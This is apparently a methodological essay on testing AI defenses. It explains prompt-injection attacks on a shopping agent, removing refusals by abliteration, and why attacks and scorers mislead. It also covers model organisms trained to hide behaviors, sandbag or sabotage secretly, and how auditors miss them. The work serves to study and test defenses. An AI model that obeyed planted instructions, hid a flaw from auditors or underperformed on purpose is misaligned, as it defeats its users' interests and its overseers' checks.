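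Other researchers have tried to make the choice of attack more systematic. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when AutoAttack's creators tried it on more than 50 defended models, in all but one case it found lower robust accuracy than previously reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, rank versions of gradient attacks under equal conditions so that researchers can choose a reliable one. A good ranking makes a team less likely to start with a weak attack, but it does not show that the attack works against a new defense, as AutoAttack's results on *Ensemble everything everywhere* illustrate.

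The same mistake has appeared in research on privacy. In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct pictures, such as faces, like those in its training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) argues that researchers have built defenses that alter the gradient and then tested them with fixed attacks and settings. The privacy they measured may come from the test rather than the defenses, because adapting the attack recovers much more from most of them.

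### Is there an equivalent for language models?

The idea behind the binarization test carries over to text, but the method needs changes because text consists of tokens (words or parts of words), and an attacker cannot change a token by 3% the way they can change a color value. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) studied two automated attacks that search for a short string of tokens to make a chatbot produce toxic words.

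The attacks rarely worked on Vicuna, a chatbot whose developers had trained it to avoid such output. When the string came before the user's question, the stronger attack, ARCA, succeeded in 6% of cases on Vicuna and only 2% on LLaMA, the model from which Vicuna was made, which had no such training. The low rate on Vicuna was therefore weak evidence of robustness. When the string came after the question, ARCA succeeded in 8% of cases on Vicuna and 61% on LLaMA, so the training did seem to help there. The researchers still didn't know whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were too weak, so they adapted the approach of Zimmermann and colleagues to find out.

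The researchers found a weakness by trying huge numbers of strings, rather than planting one. After the word "Barack", a language model nearly always continues with "Obama". But if the text before it is "The first name [", the model will probably close the bracket instead. The researchers took passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million different strings in front of each and recorded the next token the model produced. They then chose a result with a probability of about one in a million and tested whether the attacks could find any string that produced it. They knew that at least one such string existed because they had already found it.

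ARCA solved 11.1% of these tests and the other attack, GBDA, solved 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Their failures on Vicuna were therefore poor evidence that it was robust.

This test is weaker than the original in that Carlini and colleagues ran it only on GPT-2, a small, older model without safety training, because trying so many strings takes a lot of compute. They reasoned that an attack that fails on an easy model is unlikely to succeed on a harder one, so a failed test is informative. A pass would be less informative, because Vicuna's training might still obstruct an attack that works on GPT-2.

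They also attacked chatbots that accept images, where an attacker can use gradients to adjust the image. All four chatbots tested produced the toxic text every time. Since some inputs could make these models produce it, it became more plausible that the text attacks had failed because they were weak.

The check with an unlimited attack is hard to apply to language models. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always turn a cat into a dog, but being free to write any text doesn't guarantee a way to make a chatbot comply. Schwinn and colleagues observed in 2025 that even unlimited attacks could not break language models without considerable manual work, and that automated ones typically fell well short of 100% success on undefended models. When an unlimited text attack fails, the attack may be weak, or there may be no text that would make the model comply. Attacks that combined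 human-written prompts with automated search came close to 100% success, which is one reason to adapt attacks to the model being tested.

For the shopping agent, the nearest equivalent to the binarization test would be to train a copy of the defended agent, with its guard and page reader still in place, to obey certain planted instructions. The red team would then check whether its usual search for attack wordings finds one that works. This test would be most useful when a program writes the attacks and revises them based on the agent's responses. If the guard answers every suspicious message with the same refusal, the program can't tell which wording came closest, so its search can stall much as it would with a masked gradient. An attacker who started with a better paragraph might still get through.

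## The steps between a planted instruction and a counted success

An attack on the shopping agent has to get through five steps before it counts as a success:

1. Delivery: the planted text is on the page, and the software between the page and the model passes it on intact.
2. Reading: the agent opens that part of the page, and the model can make out the words.
3. Obeying: the model treats the text as an instruction to follow, not as information about coffee machines.
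4. Ability: the model manages to carry out the instruction with the tools it has.
5. Scoring: the scorer records what happened.

Each step has its own rate, counted only among the attempts that got through the earlier steps. If the scorer raises no false alarms, the product of the five rates is the success rate that the team reports:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = r_{\text{deliver}} \times r_{\text{read}} \times r_{\text{obey}} \times r_{\text{able}} \times r_{\text{score}}$$

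Suppose the text always arrives, the agent reads it 90% of the time and obeys 80% of what it reads. It finishes only 10% of the thefts it starts, and the scorer catches 90% of the finished ones. Then

$$1.0 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.0648$$

The team records about 13 thefts in 200 attempts, or 6.5%. The company then switches to a more capable model that obeys just as often but completes every theft it attempts. The ability rate rises from 0.1 to 1.0 and the success rate rises to about 65%, although the agent's resistance has not changed. A capable model that obeyed only 8% of the instructions it read would also have a 6.5% success rate, so that rate alone cannot distinguish it from the first model, which obeys ten times as often but usually fails to complete the theft.

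To tell the two apart, the team has to test the steps separately.

| Step | A control that tests it |
|---|---|
| Delivery | Save the exact input that the model received and look for the planted text |
| Reading | Ask a question that only the planted part of the page answers |
| Obeying | Plant a harmless instruction with an unmistakable result |
| Ability | Give the model the attacker's task as an ordinary user request |
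| Scoring | Run the scorer on known thefts and on runs without an attack |

If few attempts reach the later steps, the attack logs contain little evidence about them. If an agent obeys in 10 of 200 runs and finishes none of the 10 thefts, the 95% upper bound on how often it can complete the theft once it obeys is still 26%. In a separate control, the team can have the agent attempt the attacker's task as many times as needed.

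### Delivery and reading

A defense can accidentally stop a planted instruction from reaching the model. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, tested a defense called Pictionary, which turns emails, web pages and other untrusted text into pictures before the model sees them. Developers mostly train models to follow written instructions and to describe pictures, so a model should be less inclined to obey an instruction in a picture. In one test, the agent's tools returned outputs so long that some of the pictures exceeded the 8,000-pixel height limit of Anthropic's interface, which rejected them. None of the attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in this test, but it also completed only 14% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 90% when it received plain text. In many of those runs the model never received the pictures, so the failed attacks are not evidence that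 it resisted them.

An agent that can't see its tool results usually can't do its job, so the completion rate on ordinary tasks is an easy way to check whether those results reach it. When the team split the long outputs into several pictures, Haiku completed 99% of its tasks. But Haiku had also resisted every attack in plain text, so this test could not show whether the pictures protected it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was more informative because attacks on it succeeded in 12% of cases with plain text. That rate fell to 1% with a single tall picture and stayed there when splitting the pictures raised task completion from 20% to 70%.

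The team also checked that models could read the pictures. In another test, the attacker's instruction was in the middle of a document, and the user asked three factual questions about it. Switching from text to pictures cut the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 mini from 75% to zero, but the model still answered the questions correctly. In a separate experiment, six models nearly always followed a harmless instruction given only as a picture. This is a positive control for the picture channel because it shows that models can act on words in a picture.

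An agent may also never read the planted text because its task doesn't require it. In *WASP*, a 2025 benchmark of attacks on web agents, the agent's task is to comment on or upvote a post that contains a planted instruction, and it can do either without reading the post. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) sorts web tasks by whether the agent has to read untrusted content. An agent can filter a shop's products for pink shirts without reading untrusted content, but it has to read customer reviews to answer a question about them.

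Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, tested two unprotected agents on both kinds of task. On 42 tasks adapted from *WASP*, where the agents did not need the planted text, attacks succeeded on 4.8% of tasks for an agent using Qwen3.8-27B and 7.1% for one using GPT-5.6-Luna. On 65 tasks that required reading the planted text, attacks succeeded on 46.2% and 38.5% of tasks, respectively. The two sets also differ in their websites, wording and attacker goals, so the need to read the planted text may explain only part of the gap. Even so, a tester who ran only the first set would have thought both agents fairly resistant.

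### Obeying

The rate at the third step comes closest to what people usually mean by a model's resistance. A harmless instruction is a convenient way to measure it. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which trains models to ignore injected instructions, uses test injections that each have a "witness word", which will almost certainly appear in the answer if the model follows the injection and almost never otherwise. Asking the shopping agent to end its answer with "teapot" works the same way.

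Zhang and colleagues have evidence that Pictionary works at this step. They trained three open models to follow harmless instructions in pictures, with no attacks in the training data. Attacks through pictures then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often, probably because the models had learned to follow instructions in pictures. Some of the increase could instead have come from the models getting better at reading pictures.

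A model may also disobey because it recognizes a test. Seip and colleagues saw models notice web addresses that pointed to the testers' own machine and correctly conclude that the website was a mock-up, so the team substituted realistic addresses. The team also removed the words "ATTENTION ATTENTION" from the planted texts, because safety-trained models used them to recognize an injection. If testers leave such clues in, an attack may fail in the test and still work on a real website.

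Some agents start to obey and then stop. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, records separately whether an agent engages with planted content and whether it meets the attacker's goal. Agents engaged with planted pop-ups in 52.4% of cases, but the attack succeeded in only 17.1%. An agent that follows the attacker's link and then stops hasn't met the attacker's goal, but it has still been exposed to whatever else is on the attacker's page.

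The same benchmark includes four kinds of attack that alter the web environment. GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with at most 5.4% of the attacks of any one kind, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with at most 2.3%. The older GPT-4o engaged with pop-ups 83.3% of the time, so the low rates were probably not caused by faulty pop-ups. However, direct prompt injection succeeded against each of the newer models about a third of the time.

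### Ability

*WASP* shows how misleading a low success rate can be when agents are not very capable. It reports two rates for each agent. The intermediate rate is the share of runs in which a language-model judge finds that the planted text diverted the agent from the user's task. The end-to-end rate is the share in which the agent completed the attacker's goal, such as deleting a project or handing over an access token. A program checks the website's final state to determine whether the agent did so.

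Across the agents in the study, the intermediate rate ranged from 17% to 86%, but the end-to-end rate never exceeded 17%. One agent used GPT-4o-mini with a defense that gives text from web pages the lowest priority. The planted text diverted it in 54% of runs, yet it never completed an attacker's goal, a situation *WASP* describes as "security by incompetence". Judged only by its end-to-end rate of zero, the agent would look perfectly secure.

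The AgentDojo test environment checks whether a model can do each attacker's task by also running the task on its own, as if the user had asked for it (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). If a model cannot do the task even then, its failure to do it for an attacker is not evidence of resistance.

The check can mislead if a model refuses the user's request because it sounds harmful, since the refusal can be mistaken for inability. It can also mislead because a task that is easy on its own may be harder in the middle of another job. One AgentDojo attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email away the user's personal information. Debenedetti and colleagues report that GPT-4o never did both during an attack, though it often did one of them.

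Scores on ordinary tasks also help explain low attack rates. In the 2024 results, Command R+ completed 25% of ordinary tasks and 1% of the attackers' tasks, while GPT-4o completed 69% and 48%. Limited ability to complete tasks could easily account for the low attack rate on Command R+, but it is a poor explanation for Claude 3 Opus, which completed 67% of ordinary tasks and only 11% of the attackers'.

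Testers can also leave out tasks that a model cannot do. *AgentLSD* (2026) plants traps for AI agents that work on security challenges, where an agent proves a break-in by capturing a hidden string called a flag. Without traps, the agents captured 136 flags in 330 trials. For each model, the study compares captures with and without traps only on flags that the model had captured at least once without traps.

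Another approach is to make the attacker's goal easier. Seip and colleagues point out that an agent may appear to resist an attack only because obeying is too much work. They included goals that the agent could reach on the current page, one page away or several pages away, and added one that required only clicking a link. If an agent doesn't click even that link, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

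If the defense is a barrier around the agent, testers can bypass the model. *ceLLMate* (2025) presents a sandbox that restricts what a browser agent may do. The attacks in *WASP* rarely ran to completion, so they were a weak test of the sandbox. *ceLLMate* instead used a script that performed the attacker's actions directly, as if an agent had already read and obeyed the planted instructions, and the sandbox blocked all 12 attacks. If the same script succeeds with the sandbox off, the failures can be attributed to the sandbox.

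### How much of the ability gap newer agents have closed

On short tasks, newer agents have closed most of this gap. In the tasks that required reading the planted text, the two unprotected agents that Seip and colleagues tested completed 95.4% and 98.5% of what the user asked. They also reached the attacker's goal far more often than the agents in *WASP* did, though the attacks were different. On a small set of general desktop tasks without attacks, each agent completed only 58.3%, so some attacks on harder tasks probably still fail because the agent lacks the skill to carry them out.

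*MUZZLE* (2026), an automated red-teaming tool, offers more evidence that agents' ability to carry out an attacker's goal is no longer the main obstacle. On a set of goals that agents had already carried out at least once, the fixed wording from *WASP* succeeded 20% of the time, while the tool's own attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time. Since the agents could achieve these goals, most failures of the fixed wording must have come from an earlier step.

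The relation between a model's capability and attack success also seems to have changed. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. By contrast, Hofer and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 45.2% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but only about 5% on GPT-5. GPT-5 is much more capable, so resistance explains its low rate better than an inability to carry out the planted instructions.

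Seip and colleagues also tried ten of their harder attacks on two Claude models. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed all ten user tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times sending a sales report to an impostor who had emailed from a lookalike address. Opus was clearly able to do the tasks, and Sonnet's failures show that at least two of the attacks were viable. But ten attempts is a small sample, and Anthropic's safety classifiers were switched on, so they may account for some of the resistance.

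### Models that ask before acting

A capable model can also put off an action because it lacks information. When Zhang and colleagues ran AgentDojo on Claude Haiku 4.5 with the default system prompt, no attack succeeded. They then read some of the traces, which record what an agent did step by step, and found that the model had often deferred financial actions because the instructions lacked details.

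The default prompt that Debenedetti and colleagues published tells models not to make assumptions about missing values. An additional prompt for Claude Sonnet tells it to ask the user for any missing value that a tool requires. But a run ends when the agent sends the user a message, so nobody answers. If the agent is about to transfer money to the attacker but stops to ask for the amount, the scorer records a failed attack.

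Zhang and colleagues instead used an "autonomy" prompt to tell Haiku that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. Seven fixed attack wordings then succeeded in two of 130 cases with plain text (1.5%) and one of 130 with pictures (0.8%). The team also pooled attacks from two automated searches and 144 hours of human red-teaming, and counted a case as compromised if any attack in the pool succeeded. On banking tasks, 97.6% of cases were compromised with plain text and 9.5% with pictures.

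The autonomy prompt probably accounts for little of this increase, since the success rate with the fixed wordings was still only 1.5%. Most of the increase came from stronger attacks. But if Haiku had kept deferring, its success rate with plain text might have stayed near zero, and the team could not have seen how much the pictures helped.

Whether deferring to the user counts as resistance depends on what the company claims. If the product uses the cautious prompt and has a user who answers questions, the agent can ask about an unexpected transfer and give the user a chance to stop it. If the company later tells the agent to work unattended, that protection disappears, even though the model is the same.

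### Scorers that miss things and scorers that invent them

In 2026, a team that tested models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal while appearing to cooperate, found errors in both directions. In one scenario, the model learned that its developers were about to deploy a harmful AI system alongside it. The usual detector looked for secret sabotage and recorded a response from Claude Opus 4.6 in 12% of 60 runs. The team then built a classifier that also counted open objections and checked it against 35 hand-labeled transcripts. According to this classifier, the model responded in every run, openly in 88% and secretly in 12%.

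The detector had counted secret sabotage correctly. The mistake was to treat its count as a measure of whether the model reacted at all. A red team makes the same mistake if its scorer checks only outgoing email and the agent leaks the order history through a web link.

The same project also produced a false signal of scheming. OpenAI's o1 seemed to misbehave 40 percentage points more often when it believed it was in real use than when it believed it was in a test. In these scenarios, the testers had created an empty file for the model to fill in. The scorer checked the file after the model's first action, found that the required items were missing and recorded a violation before the model had written anything. Nothing the model did later could remove the violation, so repeating the test would only have produced more false positives. Of the 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives, and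 the gap fell to zero after the team corrected them.

Scorers also have to handle attacks that partly succeed. AgentDojo's strict rule treats a transfer to the wrong account as a failed attack. When Zhang and colleagues also counted harmful attempts with wrong or missing details, the success rate on GPT-5.4 mini rose from 29.2% to 32.3% with plain text and from 7.7% to 12.3% with pictures. One possible reason for the rise with pictures is that the model sometimes misread details in them. Under the strict rule, a misread account number would count as resistance. Using pictures still helped a great deal under the broader count.

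Making a judge stricter can reduce false positives but also make it miss more real cases. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, asked language models to compare two answers and name the better one or declare a tie. With a neutral prompt, a judge based on Qwen2.5-32B preferred one of two equally good answers 25.8% of the time, and a stricter prompt cut this to zero. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the judge with the stricter prompt picked the better answer 50% of the time, down from 94%, and called more of these pairs ties.

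That experiment was small and exploratory, and the team had not randomized which comparisons used the strict prompt. In a larger, randomized experiment with 102 new tasks, the same judge never preferred one of two identical answers under either prompt. It chose the better of two different answers 82.4% of the time with the neutral prompt and 58.8% with the strict one.

A similar loss in a judge that detects thefts could make a useless defense look effective. If the true theft rate is 20%, the measured rate is 18.8% with a judge that catches 94% of thefts and 10% with one that catches 50%. A company that switched from the first judge to the second while changing its defense might conclude that the new defense had nearly halved the theft rate.

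### Why a positive control needs a negative control beside it

A judge that always declares a tie passes a negative control in which it compares two identical answers. Similarly, a scorer that reports a theft in every run passes any positive control. Testers need both controls to show that a scorer can distinguish a theft from an ordinary run.

Let $t$ be the true theft rate, $s$ the share of thefts that the scorer catches and $f$ the share of runs without a theft in which it reports one anyway. The measured rate $m$ is then

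$$m = st + f(1-t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

In the worked example, the true rate is 7.2% and the scorer catches 90% of thefts. If the scorer also reports a theft in 5% of the other runs, the team records 11.1% instead of 6.5%. The team can estimate $f$ from runs on clean pages and use the second formula to recover the true rate. Abbott's formula, which mosquito researchers use, is the special case in which $s$ is 1.

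False alarms are most dangerous when they affect the susceptible baseline but not the defended model. Suppose the page reader drops every planted paragraph, so the instructions never reach either model. The baseline often opens the order history before it answers, which the scorer mistakes for theft, and the defended agent doesn't. The scorer therefore counts many thefts by the baseline and none by the defended agent, and the team wrongly concludes that the instructions got through and the defended agent resisted them. Running both models on clean pages would reveal the error, but running the defended agent alone would not, because only the baseline triggers the false alarms.

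Negative controls should also include the unusual inputs that come up in real tests, such as the blank answer a crashed agent can leave. Usami and colleagues found that a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie in all 40 comparisons of identical ordinary text, but picked a winner in all 80 comparisons of blank answers. Data from earlier runs can also cause false alarms, so Seip and colleagues' scorer counts only database entries that appeared after the current run began.

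If the outcome an attacker wants might happen without the attack, a test needs a negative control even when its scorer is perfect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied sellers who plant instructions in their own product information so that a user's agent will promote the product. The user might have chosen that product on its merits, so the team ran the same tasks with neutral product information. In the setting with the largest effect, the planted instructions raised the share of simulated users who chose the product by an average of 77.4 percentage points. Without the neutral runs, the team would have credited the attack with sales the seller would have made anyway.

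## Choosing a model that should give way

Even if the page reader, the email tool and the scorer all pass their checks, a red team still doesn't know whether its planted paragraph would get any model to steal an order history. To find out, it needs to test the paragraph on a susceptible baseline, for which there are six main candidates.

| Baseline | What it shares with the defended model | What its failure proves | How it can mislead |
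|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, defense removed | Everything except the defense | The attack works on the underlying model | The model may resist without the defense |
| Helpful-only version | Pretraining and most skills | The model can do the harmful task and the scorer can detect it | It may comply without any attack |
| Version with refusal removed | Nearly all of its weights | The same, if the removal worked | The removal may fail or damage other skills |
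| Pretrained model | Knowledge | Some text can draw out the behavior | It continues text and may not follow instructions or use tools |
| Older or smaller model | The test setup, perhaps the model family | The channel is open | It may be easily confused, or may not understand the attack |
| Model organism | Often the original model | The test can detect this planted flaw | The flaw may be unusually easy to find, or hardly there |

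Biologists would call some of these knockouts. The essay *on model organisms 1* explains that biologists learn what a gene does by making a version of an animal without it. If removing a gene turns brown mice white, the gene probably had something to do with brown pigment. A model without its guard or refusal training similarly lacks one part but shares nearly everything else with the defended model. AI researchers usually make their model organisms by adding a flaw instead.

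### Removing the safeguards

The closest baseline is the defended model with its defense switched off. It has the same skills and reads pages in much the same way, so if it sends the order history and the defended agent doesn't, the defense is the likely reason. But the undefended model may also resist the attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every plain-text attack in the first test of the Pictionary defense, so it could not serve as a positive control there.

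A company can switch off a guard in a moment, but it can't switch off safety training, which changes the model's weights. A developer who wants a version without that training, called a helpful-only model, has to keep or train one, so outside red teams can seldom get one.

A less obvious drawback of testing jailbreaks on a helpful-only model is that there is usually no refusal to overcome. Suppose a jailbreak hides a request for a phishing email inside a story, and the model writes the email. This shows that the model can write such an email and that the judge recognizes one, but not that the story can overcome a refusal, because the model would probably have written the email for the bare request too. The team can still compare the answers to the two prompts. If the model writes a convincing email for the bare request but a useless one for the story, the story makes the answer worse, and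 that may also be why the attack fails on the defended model.

A helpful-only model is also less certain to give way to prompt injection. Recognizing that an instruction on a product page comes from someone other than the user is a different skill from refusing harmful requests, and the developer may have trained both versions of the model to do it.

If a model's weights are public, researchers can make a rough substitute for a helpful-only version. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, find a direction that separates the two, and remove it, either while the model runs or by editing its weights. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, removed the direction while the models ran. They tested ten models, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Refusals of harmful prompts fell most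 for Llama 3.3, but Qwen3 refused as often as before. Refusals also changed very little for a small model pretrained on several kinds of safety data.

A team that used the edited Qwen3 as its susceptible baseline would in effect be testing a second defended model. Teams should therefore check that an edited model answers plain harmful requests before attacking it. The result of this check depends on the judge. Two people agreed on 195 of 200 labels and ChatGPT-5 closely matched them, but several smaller judges undercounted the edited models' refusals, which could make a failed edit look successful. Agnihotri and colleagues also recorded only whether a model refused, so a rambling, useless answer could count as compliance.

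The pretrained model, before any safety training, has most of the defended model's knowledge but has learned only to continue text, so it might treat a planted instruction as the start of a web page and write the rest. It may not be able to run the shopping agent's loop of tool calls, so it is mainly useful for simple text attacks. Even with those, it isn't always easier to attack. One of Carlini and colleagues' automated attacks, placed before the question, succeeded less often on LLaMA than on Vicuna, the chatbot made from it.

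### The transfer problem

Older and smaller models are the easiest baselines to get, and attacks often succeed on them, but it is less clear what such a success implies about a stronger model.

A weak model may give way because it loses track of who said what in a long context and obeys any sentence in the imperative, even a washing instruction on a page about aprons. A strong model that keeps track of its sources doesn't have this weakness, though it may have others, such as accepting a well-forged notice from the shop. In the earlier formula, the weak model's failure raises $v$, the probability that the channel was open. It provides little evidence about $q$, the chance that one attempt would succeed against a strong but vulnerable model, because the two models would fail for different reasons.

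A weak model may also resist an attack because it doesn't understand the instructions. Suppose the planted text is a fake warranty notice with instructions to work out which past orders are affected and email a list of them to a claims desk. A small model may not connect the notice with the order history, so it carries on comparing coffee machines. A stronger model might see the connection and send the data. If the red team drops every attack that fails on its baseline, it may drop the ones most likely to work on the defended agent.

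The baseline model also has to be able to do the task. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models trained to underperform at finding hard software vulnerabilities while remaining able to describe them accurately. None fully kept that ability, partly because even the original model could not find the hard vulnerabilities reliably and partly because the judge was strict. If an elicitation method fails on such a model, the model may have had little hidden knowledge to reveal.

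A team can reduce the transfer problem by choosing a baseline that completes about as many ordinary tasks as the defended agent and can do the attacker's task when a user asks for it. Using baselines from two or three model families also helps, since they are less likely to share an unusual weakness. Neither step shows that the defended model would fail in the same way as the baselines.

### Graded baselines

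A baseline that gives way to anything is a poor control, for much the same reason that a drug with a huge effect is a poor control in a QT study. Suppose a bare instruction to email the order history works on the baseline in 190 of 200 attempts, and the red team's carefully written paragraph works in 194. The channel is open, but the team has no evidence that its writing added anything. On a more resistant baseline, the bare instruction might work 4 times and the paragraph 60 times, which would show that the paragraph can overcome some resistance, as it must to affect the defended agent.

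Several baselines of increasing resistance are better than one. Suppose the attack succeeds on three baselines in 190, 70 and 9 of 200 attempts, and never on the defended agent. The third baseline shows that the test can detect a model that gives way only 4.5% of the time. If the scorer missed nine in ten thefts, the counts would be about 19, 7 and 1. The first baseline would still show that the channel is open, but the third would look almost as robust as the defended agent, so the team would know that the zero is only weak evidence of robustness.

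Such a series is hard to assemble from existing models, which differ in many other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, use a technique that could help. They blend the weights of a flawed model, $W_{\text{flawed}}$, with those of the original it came from, $W_0$:

$$W = (1-\lambda)\,W_0 + \lambda\,W_{\text{flawed}}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the flawed model and setting it to 0 gives the original. They use blending to repair side effects of planting a flaw, but it can also roughly control the flaw's strength. That strength doesn't change in proportion to $\lambda$, though. One of their models showed its planted bias in 72% of the relevant cases at $\lambda = 1$ and about as often at $\lambda = 0.8$, but by 0.6 the rate had fallen below their minimum. A red team would therefore have to measure how weak each blend is instead of inferring it from $\lambda$.

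### Planted flaws and password-locked models

Testers know what is wrong with a model organism because they put the flaw there. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual reason for building one. When misbehavior arises naturally, researchers often don't know the model's true state and find it hard to rule out other explanations for what they see.

Red teams can attack a model organism trained to obey certain planted instructions, or audit one trained to hide a bad habit and see whether they discover it. Most of the evidence comes from audits, but an audit that finds nothing is ambiguous in the same way as a failed attack.

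Password-locked models are an early case. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, wanted to know whether developers could uncover an ability that a model has but doesn't show. They knew of only a few natural examples, so they made their own:

1. They took a capable model and trained it to give good answers when the prompt contained a password.
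2. They trained it to imitate a much weaker model when the password was absent. In the coding test, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion.
3. They tried to recover the hidden ability by further training, without using the password.
4. They compared the recovered performance with the model's performance when given the password.

The password run is a positive control for ability. If a method recovers only a third of the performance the password unlocks, the method has fallen short, because the model can do better.

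Most methods were good at recovering the hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, including skills locked with different passwords. When the examples were poor but good answers could be recognized, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for them) often recovered most of the hidden performance. But on one task, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, training on high-quality examples never reached the performance that the password unlocked.

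These results suggest that if testers have good examples to train a model on and still fail to draw out an ability, that is decent evidence that the model lacks it. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the method may be unreliable for abilities beyond those of the people writing the examples, so a failure there is weaker evidence.

### How often auditors find a planted flaw

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Some were obvious, such as always flattering the user. Others appeared only in particular situations. One was a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

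They trained four models for each behavior, 56 in total. Two of the four learned from sample conversations in which the assistant showed the behavior. The other two learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional AI called PRISM-4 had shown it. Many of the models readily confessed to the behavior when asked, so the team trained them not to. One training method gave them good answers to imitate, and a tougher one, KTO, also penalized confessions.

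An investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. The table shows the investigator's success rate across all models for some of these conditions.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
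|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of a chat, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Some tools made the investigator worse. Steering models toward honesty often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. A miss can also mean that the investigator never used the tool. When it had a tool for making the model continue plain text but no helper to write the openings, it left the tool unused in two thirds of its runs.

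The training method affected the investigator's success about as much as the tool did. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned from documents and had milder training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that learned from conversations and had tougher training against confessing, and on those models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

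This difference affects how much evidence a clean audit provides. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and that the investigator never accuses a clean model. If the investigator finds 51.3% of flaws, a clean audit lowers the probability of a flaw to 33%. If it finds 22.2%, a clean audit lowers the probability only to 44%. An auditor who had practiced only on the easier models would trust a clean audit of a harder one too much.

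The strength of the planted behavior doesn't explain all of this variation. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models, including a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted seven training methods so that, for each quirk, nearly all versions showed it about equally often. Tools that read a model's internal activity still varied widely in how well they revealed the quirk, and the training method that made a quirk easiest to detect differed from one quirk to another.

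Szablewski and colleagues trained new models on the answers of quirky ones, and the quirks the new models picked up were especially hard to detect. One tool identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in the new ones, although both groups showed their quirks about equally often. The researchers recommend testing a detection method on models built in many different ways, and not treating the result on any single model as meaningful.

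### Checking that the flaw is there

A model organism is a useful control only if it has the flaw its makers intended. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested smaller versions of 13 AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, against two requirements set in advance. A model had to show its intended behavior in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B did.

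Only seven of the 13 models passed, and the six that failed included the flattery, self-promotion and secret-loyalty models. This check doesn't overturn AuditBench's main results, because those come from the larger Llama models, which showed their behaviors more often than the original Llama in AuditBench's own tests. But an auditor who missed the secret loyalty in the smaller model would not know whether the audit was weak or the model barely had the loyalty.

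A planted flaw can also appear where it shouldn't. Wang and colleagues trained models to make biased medical decisions, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. They measured how often each model chose the biased answer for women, and how often it still did when they changed only the patient's sex. A model that diagnosed everyone with rheumatoid arthritis would score high on the first measure without having a gender bias. Models trained with one recipe did sometimes give the biased answer for men too.

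A red team can check its baseline for the same fault by running it on clean pages.

Wang and colleagues audited 163 models that passed both measures, including models with biases about patients' age and race. They also checked how much of the original model's ability each one had kept, and whether this predicted how easily its bias came to light. It did, but in different directions:

- Gender-biased models that had kept more of the original's conversational ability revealed less of their bias to a tool that translates internal activity into words (a correlation of −0.40).
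- Race-biased models that had kept more medical accuracy revealed more of it to the same tool (0.49).

An auditor with no special tools did better on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (0.79). These are correlations, so they don't show that the damage itself made a bias easier or harder to find. But they point in different directions, so a team that knows its model organism is damaged can't assume that the flaw was easier to find than a natural one.

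### Ten attacks that could not tell flawed models from clean ones

Kane and colleagues also built five flawed models, each with a matching clean control. The flawed models misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their answers. One left out obvious safety warnings, for example, and another did only part of a long task. The controls learned from the same kinds of prompts but always behaved well.

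The team tried ten attacks on each pair and collected 100 answers per attack from each model. The attacks were meant to get a model to reveal its habit, so the judge looked for an admission, a recognizable description or a plausible explanation of it. By this measure, the flawed models and the clean controls revealed the habit at indistinguishable rates.

The wording of the attacks probably explains much of this. Five of them began the model's answer with an admission of the fault, and the other five gave the model a text to continue that presented the fault as an established fact. A clean model that carries on from either opening will produce a confession to something it doesn't do.

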